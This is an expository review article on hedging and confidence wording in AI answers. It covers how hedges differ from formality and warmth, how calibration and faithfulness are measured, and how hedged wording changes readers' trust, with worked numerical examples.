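# Cautious wording and accuracy in AI answers: how tone shapes the judgements of users and evaluators

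## Hedging, formality, warmth and accuracy as separate properties

A large language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to a question or an instruction. People use these models to look up facts, read medical results and draft contracts, and many of them could not check the answers themselves. They judge an answer partly by how it sounds. The people and programs that grade models during development also do this to some extent, and developers use those grades in training, so judging by tone can affect the tone of later answers. A common worry is that cautious or professional-sounding answers earn more trust than they deserve. Whether they do depends on how tone and correctness are related, and they need not be related at all.

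Take the question of when the Suez Canal opened. The right answer is 1869. Digging began in 1859, which makes 1859 a natural mistake.

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The Suez Canal opened in 1869. | I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869, but I'm not sure. |
| Wrong | The Suez Canal opened in 1859. | I think the Suez Canal opened in 1859, but I'm not sure. |

A reader who does not know the date and sees only one of these four sentences can tell its column (how it is worded) but not its row (whether the date is correct), which is what the reader wants to know.

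Researchers can change how confident an answer sounds while keeping it correct. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had a commercial model write fifty versions of the correct answer to each of 100 factual questions, from barely confident to highly confident, in seven languages. Native speakers then read a sample and gave lower and upper bounds for the model's apparent confidence that its answer was correct. Although every answer was correct, the English readers' bounds averaged about 39% and 61% across all the wordings.

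### What counts as a hedge

The linguistic term goes back to Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, who used it for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". These words adjust how far something belongs to a category, rather than express doubt. Psychologists had found that people rank robins above chickens, and chickens above penguins, as examples of a bird. Lakoff modelled this with fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. A man of 5'7" might be tall to degree 0.3 and a man of 5'11" to degree 0.8. "Sort of" raises the middling values and reduces the top ones to zero, so "a penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is fully a bird.

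A hedge can qualify the content of a sentence without expressing doubt. Someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird", for example, may have no doubts about penguins. The sense of hedging that matters for trust emerged when linguists began to study the speaker's commitment to what is said. Fraser (1975), in *Hedged performatives*, studied sentences such as "I must advise you to remain quiet", where a modal verb precedes a verb that performs an act, such as advising or promising. The "must" relieves the speaker of some of the responsibility for the advice, as Markkanen and Schröder (1997) explain in *Hedging*, a survey of how the concept spread. Fraser's later definition, which Malmström (2015) quotes in *Preaching in uncertain terms*, covers both senses, since it says that a speaker hedges by weakening either the meaning of one expression or the force of the whole speech act. Prince, Frader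 and Bosk had made much the same distinction in 1982, based on conversations between physicians. "His feet were sort of blue" changes what the physician claims about the feet, while "I think his feet were blue" keeps the claim the same but changes how firmly the physician stands behind it.

In AI answers, a hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "I think", "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Benton and van Elswyk, in *Hedged Assertion*, sort hedges into phrases that report a weak attitude ("I believe", "I suspect") and phrases that point to weak evidence ("reportedly", "apparently", "maybe"). They also show why hedges can't be identified from a list of words. "Jane probably left the party" is hedged as an answer to "Who left the party?" but not as an answer to "Who probably left the party?", because the second question asks about probability. Likewise,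 a model that answers "rain is likely" to a question about the chance of rain has not hedged, though a program that counts hedge words would count "likely" as one.

An *epistemic marker* is any wording that signals how sure the speaker is. It can be a weakener, which signals doubt, or a strengthener, such as "definitely", which signals certainty. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, define the term more narrowly, as an expression of caution or ambiguity, but they also count the absence of any marker as a marker. That seems right, because a plain statement isn't neutral. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that such a statement signals knowledge. If someone says that the corgi lay down, a listener can ask "How do you know?", but the question would be out of place if the speaker had said "probably". *Assertiveness*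 is how certain an answer sounds to a reader, regardless of how likely the model is to be right.

### Why speakers hedge

Van Elswyk argues that hedges exist because they report doubt. Speakers hedge to warn hearers that it is risky to take a claim as known. If speakers hedged only to protect themselves, hearers would gain nothing by paying attention to hedges, and the practice would die out. English also has other phrases that serve only to protect the speaker, such as "you didn't hear this from me, but", which shields the speaker's reputation without weakening the claim.

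People who have learned to hedge for one purpose will do it for others, and linguists most often mention politeness as the motive. Malmström studied sermons from three Christian denominations in Britain and found a hedge about every 32 seconds. The preachers hedged mostly to treat the congregation as partners who were free to disagree, and when asked, they seldom cited a lack of confidence. Researchers do something similar in print. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) describes "we suggest that" as a way of leaving the verdict to one's colleagues.

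People also hedge to protect themselves from blame. Hyland found academics using "it seems that" to limit the damage to their reputations if a claim proved wrong. They also wrote "X may cause Y" when that was all the evidence supported, and readers see little difference between the two kinds of hedge. Van Elswyk shows that such caution carries little risk for the speaker. Someone who knows a thing also thinks it, so "I think" is never false when they say it, and nobody can easily catch them understating. The hearer, however, ends up with a weaker belief than the speaker could have justified. An extreme case would be a warning that a developer had a model attach to every medical answer. It might be prudent, but it could not help a patient tell the good answers from the bad ones.

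Finally, in everyday English, to hedge a question is to avoid answering it, and a model's reply can express caution without making any claim. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, treat such replies separately because they contain no answer to check for accuracy. The models they tested declined about 1% of questions under an ordinary prompt and about 10% when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. If a count of how often cautious replies are wrong included refusals along with hedged answers, it would make caution look safer than it is, because a refusal cannot be wrong.

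Hyland concedes that one often cannot tell why a writer used a given hedge. This is a bigger problem for readers than for linguists, because only hedges that express doubt help readers judge whether the answer is right. The more often a writer hedges for other reasons, the less reliably a hedge warns of a possible error.

### Formality and warmth

Formality is an impersonal, technical or professional style, as opposed to a casual one. It is easy to confuse with caution because academic prose tends to have both. Hyland counted 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words across 56 research articles, with 20.0 in marketing and 8.2 in electrical engineering. But university textbooks, which are also formal, had only about a third as many hedges as articles in the same disciplines, because they present settled knowledge and are not written to persuade sceptical experts. Casual talk, by contrast, is full of hedges.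 Johansen (2020), in *Hedging in spoken conversations by Norwegian learners of English*, found 2,357 hedging uses of just ten expressions, among them "I think", "kind of" and "you know", in some 71,000 words of informal interviews with native speakers, or about 33 per 1,000 words. Johansen counted generously and included words like "just", so the comparison with Hyland's figure is rough, but the counts would have to be very far off for hedging to be a mark of formal style.

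Warmth is a friendly or empathetic style that leads a reader to infer good intentions. It too can be combined with any of the other properties. "Great question! It opened in 1859, and what a story it is" is warm, casual, assertive and wrong. But warmth and hedging overlap, because a hedge can make a sentence gentler as well as less certain. Markkanen and Schröder cite Holmes, who found that women often used hedges to show solidarity with the listener rather than to express uncertainty. An experimenter who compares a curt answer with a gentle, hedged one has therefore changed both warmth and hedging, and either could explain a difference in trust.

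### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

*Accuracy* is the share of a model's answers that are correct. *Calibration* is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. An inaccurate model can still be perfectly calibrated, for example if it is right three times in ten and expresses 30% confidence each time.

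To measure *calibration error*, researchers usually group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are right, a gap of 15 points. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right, so there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

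*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer ranks higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, all but 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

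A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer, its calibration is perfect but its AUC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Halving every confidence in the AUC example would change the calibration but not the ranking. Terranova and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved discrimination and worsened calibration. This held whether they estimated confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers or from how often it repeats an answer when asked again.

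All of this assumes that confidence is a single number, but a word like "probably" doesn't specify one. Terranova and colleagues argue that readers interpret a hedge as a range of probabilities. In their data, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi, and readers disagreed about where it fell. Any calibration score for words is therefore imprecise too.

*Honesty* is a relation between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. A person who sincerely thinks the canal opened in 1859, and says so, is honest and wrong. Whether a language model has beliefs in the full sense is disputable, so researchers work with a substitute, the model's *internal confidence*: the probability of being right that they can estimate from the model itself. Yona and colleagues ask the same question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that do not contradict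 the original. They then score the decisiveness of the wording, as the probability that a reader would give the claim judging by the reply alone. For an answer with a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Suppose 12 of the 20 repeats agree with "1859", giving an internal confidence of 0.6. A flat statement, with decisiveness 1, scores 0.6 for faithfulness. A version hedged just enough for readers to give it a 60% chance scores a perfect 1 even though the date is wrong, because the formula does not use the true date. An accurate answer can also misreport the model's internal confidence, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reward honesty by checking answers.

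Liu and Cohan add that a model might consistently use "perhaps" when its internal confidence is high. Its wording would then be faithful to its confidence, and someone who knew how the model used the word could interpret it correctly. An ordinary reader, taking "perhaps" in its usual sense, would be misled.

### Wording as a cue to correctness

Tone is useful to a reader only if it correlates with something the reader cares about. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described the general problem in the mid-twentieth century in his lens model. A person wants to judge a property they can't observe directly, such as how far away an object is or whether a stranger is honest, and sees it only through cues, as if through a lens. A cue's *validity* is how strongly it is related to the hidden property, and its *use* is how strongly it is related to the person's judgement.

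Brunswik's followers measure a cue's validity as its correlation with the truth, and its use as its correlation with the reader's judgement. If a single cue is all that connects the judgement with the truth, the correlation between judgement and truth is the product of the two. With a validity of 0.2 and a use of 0.9, that product is 0.18. A reader who relies this heavily on tone does barely better than one who guesses, but probably believes they are doing much better.

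For trust, percentages are easier to work with. Suppose a model words half its answers plainly and hedges the other half, and that 75% of the plain ones and 65% of the hedged ones are right. The wording is then worth ten points, which is an AUC of about 0.56. Readers can go wrong with it in several ways:

| | Belief in plain answers (75% right) | Belief in hedged answers (65% right) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
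| Reader A | 90% | 40% | Makes far too much of the wording: too trusting of plain answers, too suspicious of hedged ones |
| Reader B | 85% | 75% | Gives the wording its exact worth, and trusts everything ten points too much |
| Reader C | 70% | 85% | Takes hedging as a sign of care, and over-trusts hedged answers by twenty points |

The worry about cautious answers applies mainly to Reader C, and to a lesser degree to Reader B. To show that such readers exist, a researcher needs to measure both how often people believe hedged answers and how often those answers are right. An experiment that finds people trusting one tone over another has measured only how they use tone to decide what to trust. Their preference may be sensible if the favoured tone does go with better answers.

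*Overreliance* is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, as when a student copies 1859 into an essay. *Underreliance* is rejecting one that is right, as when the student reads "I think 1869, but I'm not sure" and writes down a different year. If a hedge makes readers warier, it will tend to reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The net effect depends heavily on how much more often wrong answers are hedged than right ones.

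## Whether models hedge where they are wrong

To measure how much more often a model hedges its wrong answers than its right ones, researchers have people, or another model in their place, rate how certain each answer sounds. They then estimate the model's internal confidence, usually by asking the question several times, and check the answer against a key.

Suppose a model wrongly says that the Suez Canal "very likely" opened in 1859, which readers take to mean a 90% chance, but gives that date in only 8 of 20 repeats (40%). The wording overstates the model's confidence by 50 percentage points and gives readers little warning that the date is wrong.

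A model's wording can be a poor guide to its errors for two reasons. Its internal confidence may be as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Or its confidence may usually be lower for wrong answers, but the wording may not reflect this. Making the wording match the confidence can fix only the second problem.

### Comparing wording with internal confidence

Researchers usually test whether wording reflects a model's confidence with the faithfulness score that Yona and colleagues introduced. The score is based on the gap between how decisively a reply states a claim and how confident the model is in it, averaged across claims when there are several. Earlier work had mostly compared confidence with correctness.

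A simple average of the scores would overrate some models. If a model never hedges, its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence in that answer, so a model with an average confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands by internal confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, the average confidence across the bands.

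One study tested five models from Google and OpenAI on two sets of factual questions and scored how well the decisiveness of their answers matched their confidence. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, even when their answers changed from one attempt to the next. Telling them to hedge when uncertain usually raised the scores only slightly. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two sets, but even there the link between decisiveness and confidence was weak. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and flatly stated others that changed between attempts.

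Even a score of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but a model that attached the same fifty-fifty hedge to every answer would differ from its internal confidence by only 0.25 on average and so score 0.75. A model can therefore score well above 0.5 by hedging more, without matching its hedges any better to its confidence.

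The score also depends on the language model that Yona and colleagues used to rate how decisive each answer sounded. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested this rating method on 300 answers containing hedges that people had already rated in a survey. The model's ratings correlated at only 0.21 with the human ones. A new prompt and a different judge model raised this to 0.67. The early scores for hedged answers are therefore noisy, but the finding that models seldom hedge without being told to doesn't depend on precise ratings. *MetaFaith* also extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, and faithfulness was again poor without special instructions.

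Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, replaced the judge with a *confidence mapper*, a small model that scores how confident a sentence sounds. They collected hedged sentences from four commercial models, paid people to rate the confidence of each from 0 to 100, and trained the mapper on such ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the prompt from Yona and colleagues. It also costs almost nothing to run, so developers could use it during training. But Tao and colleagues threw out ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, keeping only 12,762 of 50,000, so the mapper predicts the average rating of readers who agree with each other more than real readers do.

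### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

Readers can't see a model's internal confidence, and they mainly need to know whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this on five publicly downloadable models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out the person or thing in question. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention doubt, so any hedging was unprompted. Two raters divided up the answers, marked them right or wrong and classified their wording.

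The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. Hedging was only a weak sign of error, with an AUC of 0.56 (0.5 is chance). Tao and colleagues found similar results when they asked questions without requesting hedges. The AUC of the wording ranged from 0.53 to 0.68 across three models and two sets of questions.

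The incomplete questions are a good test because a model that answers one has to guess what it is about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Their error rate rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, against 22.3% for complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The share of right answers with a hedge doubled, from 8.2% to 16.4%. A hedge was therefore a weaker sign of error on incomplete questions, where wrong answers were 1.7 times as likely as right ones to be hedged, compared with 2.7 times on complete questions. The models also rarely pointed out that something was missing or stated what they had assumed, doing so in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

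The hedge rates depend on how the raters defined a hedge. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" errors contained a weak hedge. The raters' initial agreement about wording was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reached perfect agreement only after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. Hedging also varied by model, with Gemma 4 31B hedging 39% of its errors and Nemotron 3 Super under 18%.

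### What a hedge is worth when errors are rare

The models in *Wrong with Confidence* got about 44% of their answers wrong, partly because many of the questions were incomplete. The paper therefore doesn't show that a more accurate model's hedged answers to ordinary questions are probably wrong. How likely they are to be wrong depends on how often the model errs and how its hedges are distributed between right and wrong answers.

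Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that an answer is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

odds after seeing a hedge = odds before × (share of wrong answers hedged ÷ share of right answers hedged).

The last term, the *likelihood ratio*, is 24.7 ÷ 11.1, or about 2.2, so a hedge slightly more than doubles the odds of an error. Without a hedge, the ratio is 75.3 ÷ 88.9, or about 0.85, which barely changes the odds.

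A model that errs 5% of the time would make 50 errors in 1,000 answers and hedge about 12 of them. It would also hedge about 105 of its 950 right answers. Only about 10% of the roughly 118 hedged answers would be wrong, compared with about 4% (38) of the 882 unhedged answers.

| Share of all answers that are wrong | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, as in *Wrong with Confidence* | 64% | 40% |
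| 20% | 36% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 4% |

A reader who rejected every hedged answer from the more accurate model would discard eight to nine right answers for each wrong one. Checking only the hedged answers would catch 12 of the 50 errors. Even if the model hedged much better, marking 80% of its errors and 10% of its right answers (a likelihood ratio of 8), a hedged answer would still be right about 70% of the time.

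This assumes that the more accurate model has the same hedge rates as the models in the study, which may not be true. A better model might hedge its remaining errors more reliably, or those errors might mainly be ones it repeats every time it is asked, with no sign of doubt. The likelihood ratio has to be measured again for each model and each kind of question, but the arithmetic applies whatever its value.

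### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

A reader who used one model for long enough might learn how often its answers with a particular hedge are right, whatever the words usually mean. This would work only if answers with that hedge were right about equally often across topics.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether the phrases models use to express confidence, called epistemic markers, predict how often their answers are right. They gave seven models seven sets of questions, ranging from school arithmetic to medicine and case law, and recorded the accuracy of answers with each marker. They then used those records to predict accuracy on new questions. The calibration error averaged 8 points when the new questions came from the same set and 18 when they came from a different one. The latter was slightly worse than the 17-point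 error when the models were asked to state their confidence as a number.

The accuracy of answers containing a given marker rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole question set, as expected from the Bayes example. Unless a model adjusts its wording to the difficulty, the same phrase precedes more errors on a hard test because the model makes more errors overall. The accuracy for each marker was steadier in stronger models. But few models had any phrase that reliably signalled a wrong answer. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set had a marker that was used at least ten times and had an accuracy below 10%.

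A marker could still reflect a steady level of internal confidence even if its accuracy changed. Liu and Cohan tested this by calculating the average internal confidence behind each marker for 13 models on 11 datasets. GPT-5's averages from one set of questions predicted the confidence behind the same markers to within 0.11 on new questions from that set, but were off by 0.26 on other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.08 and 0.12. However, its averages differed little from marker to marker, which left less room for error but also meant that its markers conveyed less.

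The two groups seem to disagree about whether models keep their markers in the same order from one dataset to another. Liu, Zong and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.21 between datasets, while most of the models that Liu and Cohan tested reached 0.68 or more. Much of the difference probably arises because Liu and Cohan ranked plain answers as a separate marker. When they left plain answers out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The distinction between hedging and not hedging thus holds up fairly well from one task to another, but finer distinctions do not. Readers can therefore learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but little from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

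Models' calibration and readers' interpretation of hedges also vary by language. Terranova and colleagues asked 23 versions of openly available models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The models' confidence was best calibrated in English, significantly better than in every other language except French, and the differences between languages remained after controlling for accuracy. Among readers, Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least confident wordings than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. A model that translated a well-chosen English hedge word for word could therefore overstate or understate its confidence. Some of these differences may come from the wordings themselves, since a commercial model wrote them and native speakers did not check them in all seven languages before the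 rating began.

### Where the warning gets lost

The evidence so far shows that a model's wording is a weak and unstable sign of error. To find out whether the problem lies in the wording or in the model's underlying confidence, researchers have to compare the two directly.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found almost no correlation (0.064) between how assertive GPT-4's explanations sounded and the model's internal certainty. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and scored its own uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues adjusted these uncertainty scores against checked examples and used the result as their measure of internal certainty. They scored assertiveness with a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on human ratings. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of 467 Americans who rated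 a sample of the explanations, with a correlation of 0.55.

That figure probably makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. For the survey, Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation. All three versions had the same certainty behind them, so pooling them moves the correlation towards zero, however well the original wording matched that certainty. The correlation was 0.14 among the original versions alone and 0.3 in the main dataset, before the survey. Both are still weak, but a model's stated confidence score is also a poor guide to its internal confidence. When Terranova and colleagues compared four confidence signals on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and, last, stated percentages.

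Tao and colleagues provide better evidence that models have useful information about their accuracy that their wording doesn't convey. They measured how well several signals separated right answers from wrong ones. For gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, the unprompted wording had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while repeated sampling, with the answers grouped by meaning, had an AUC of 0.78. For a large Qwen3 model on another set, the wording had an AUC of 0.57 and a measure based on token probabilities had 0.78. Another internal signal did no better than chance on SimpleQA. When gpt-oss-120b was asked whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" had an AUC of 0.49.

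In free-form answers, token probabilities partly reflect how natural a phrase is rather than whether it is correct. Terranova and colleagues found that hedges in such answers were somewhat better calibrated than average token probabilities, but both did poorly, with calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively.

If a model has some information about its accuracy, its only difficulty may be detecting that information. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) removed that difficulty by giving nine models the numbers to express. Each model saw 100 simulated predictions of an event such as a flood or a cancer. It chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was. The researchers counted how often a model gave a weaker phrase to a higher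 number, and deducted points for phrases it never used.

The models mostly gave the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but their phrases did not match the size of the numbers well. Supplying the exact summary statistics made the models less sensitive to whether the topic was floods or restaurants, but did not fix the problem. The results were worse for certainty than for likelihood, though the certainty test was rather harsh because the predictions were all tightly bunched. Even the least certain had a typical spread of only about 7 percentage points around a middling probability, and the most certain had a spread of under 2. A person might reasonably call all of them fairly certain, and would lose points for it. The likelihood results are harder to blame on the test. They suggest that putting a known probability into words is a separate skill, which a model can lack even when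 it is given the probability.

### Making the wording match the confidence

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to hedge when it is uncertain. Tao and colleagues found that this worked very well for some models and hardly at all for others. On SimpleQA, the instruction raised the AUC of Claude Sonnet 4's wording from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-5's AUC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, and its calibration error stayed at 0.47. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer before answering helped, with or without the instruction. The AUC figures count a refusal as an answer with zero confidence, so some of the improvement may come not from better hedging but from models declining questions they would have got wrong, which can also be useful to a reader.

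*MetaFaith* uses more elaborate instructions. One model writes a prompt telling another to reflect on its confidence and express it in its answer. Such prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and 83% of the time human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request to hedge. But when Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models, the models' average internal confidence differed less between markers. Judged by how people usually read hedges, the models had become more faithful, but their choice of one hedge over another was a weaker indication of their own confidence.

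A model that needs special instructions to hedge is of limited use to people who just type a question, so researchers have also tried to train models to hedge without them. Preference training, which tends to favour confident wording, may have made models hedge less. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. For each answer, they counted how many of the others did not contradict it, then chose a hedge for that level of agreement from a table based on studies of how people interpret such words. For example, they used "likely" for agreement between 55% and 70%, and "very likely" between 80% and 90%. They had another model work the hedge into the answer, then trained the original model on the results. The procedure needs no answer key, because it uses only the model's agreement with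 itself.

For one model, OLMo2 13B, this raised faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 when the model was instructed to express uncertainty. Faithfulness also improved on two sets of questions not used in training, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. A model that always hedged fifty-fifty would score 0.75, so the score alone is not strong evidence that the trained model hedged in the right places. The sample answers are more convincing. The trained model said it was "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*. The original model had named different directors for *Two of Us* under different prompts, and the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director".

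That reply shows a difficulty with being faithful at low confidence. If someone asks who directed a film, replying that it was probably not Bryan Elsley reflects the model's internal confidence but doesn't really answer the question. Training on self-agreement also can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten samples give 1859, the table assigns the word "certain" even if the year is wrong.

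Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in a similar way, using sentences that stronger models had written for five levels of confidence. Without any request to hedge, training raised the AUC of the model's wording from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. Telling the untrained model to hedge did better on SimpleQA, at 0.66. The weak result there is surprising, since the 200 training questions came from SimpleQA.

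An alternative is to leave the model alone and edit its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, begin by estimating how confident an answer is, from its wording, its token probabilities or repeated sampling. They represent the estimate as a spread of probabilities, to allow for readers who interpret the same hedge differently. They then correct the average of that spread, *μ*, with a curve fitted to answers already marked right or wrong:

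corrected *μ* = σ(*w* · logit(*μ*) + *b*).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns it back into a probability. The numbers *w* and *b* come from the marked answers. For example, if *w* is 1 and *b* is −1, an answer that sounds 80% certain gets a corrected confidence of about 60%. The system picks from a prepared list the five hedges whose usual interpretation is closest to the corrected spread, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer.

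This correction can lower the confidence of a whole set of answers that sound too sure, but as long as *w* is positive it cannot change how they rank by confidence. Separating right answers from wrong ones more reliably requires a better signal, which may be why repeated sampling generally worked best as the starting point. With repeated sampling, the rewriting cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions.

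Yeh and colleagues also report a gain in "faithfulness" of up to 66%, but they use the word differently from Yona and colleagues. They measure how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was correct, with a heavier penalty when readers agree on a misleading interpretation. Wording scores well if it fits the truth, whatever the model's internal confidence. Fitting wording to the truth can conflict with fitting it to internal confidence. *MetaFaith* found that existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy did little for the second aim and could even make it worse.

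The results were weakest on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the system started from the wording of the original answer, the surprise measure improved by only 11% on average, and the results varied so much between models that some may have got worse. A correction fitted on a different set of questions often worked better on MMLU than one fitted on MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues think that the models' errors of confidence on MMLU were too slight for fitting the curve well, and that a set with a stronger bias in the same direction gave a clearer correction. They measured all these gains with three language models in place of human readers, and had checked those three against human ratings that Tao and colleagues collected.

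## How hedges change what readers believe and do

Rewording answers to match a model's confidence helps only if readers respond to the wording. Someone who reads "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869, but I'm not sure" can conclude that the date is less likely to be right than if the model had stated it flatly. They can also take the hedge as a sign that the model is candid, and so probably has good grounds when it does state something flatly.

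A reader who sees a model hedge can reasonably conclude that it is candid and trust its plain answers more. Suppose that some models hedge when they are unsure and others never hedge, and that plain answers are right 90% of the time from the first kind and 70% of the time from the second. A reader who thinks the two kinds are equally likely should give a plain answer roughly an 80% chance of being right. A single hedge shows that the model is the first kind, so the reader should raise that estimate to 90% for its next plain answer. But if the model hedges at random, its plain answers are no more accurate than its hedged ones, and the extra trust is a mistake. The mistake would be hard to notice because it would affect how readers judge answers that contain no hedge.

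### Hedging by human speakers

Research on human speakers gives some support to both conclusions. Jensen (2008), in *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research*, found that readers trusted scientists more when news stories reported a study's limitations and attributed them to the scientists who had done it. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that confident witnesses seemed more credible at first, but that an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail.

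How people respond to a hedge also depends on its kind. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones. But people did not mark advisers down for giving a probability or for calling one outcome "more likely" than another. They seem to mind an adviser's self-doubt more than uncertainty about the event.

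Oba and Berger, who studied hedging in marketing, found that "probably" persuades better than "possibly", and that a personal hedge such as "I feel like" persuades better than the impersonal "it feels like". Their work led Kim, Liao and colleagues to compare personal and impersonal hedges in an AI system's answers in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024).

### How far a hedge lowers belief

Kim and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that were too hard for most people to answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One of the four groups had no AI, and the other three saw an answer to each question, attributed to "AI System A". The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers had picked the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. One of the three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began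 with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). Only the opening phrase differed between versions of an answer, so any difference in how people treated them must come from the hedge.

Participants who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time. The figure fell to 74.8% when half of the AI's answers had first-person hedges and to 77.6% when half had impersonal ones, though the second drop was small enough to be chance. People without the AI gave the same answer as it did 58.4% of the time, so much of the agreement in the other groups would have happened anyway. Participants rated their confidence in each AI answer from 1 to 5. In the first-person group, confidence averaged 3.88 for answers without hedges and 3.44 for hedged ones. In the impersonal group, the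 averages were 3.95 and 3.65.

Readers can also tell a strong hedge from a weaker one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had three models explain their answers to exam and trivia questions in wording that conveyed being "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers estimated the chance that each answer was correct, and for all three models their estimates rose with each step up in expressed confidence.

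The same experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version kept only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words. Readers believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, both close to chance. A long explanation after a hedge may therefore restore some of the belief that the hedge took away.

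One weakness of this design is that the models changed the content of their answers as well as the tone. When told to sound unsure about a question on colliding carts, GPT-3.5 gave a physical reason for doubting its own correct answer. Bad arguments, rather than hedges, may therefore have caused some of the drop in belief. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the rest of each answer the same.

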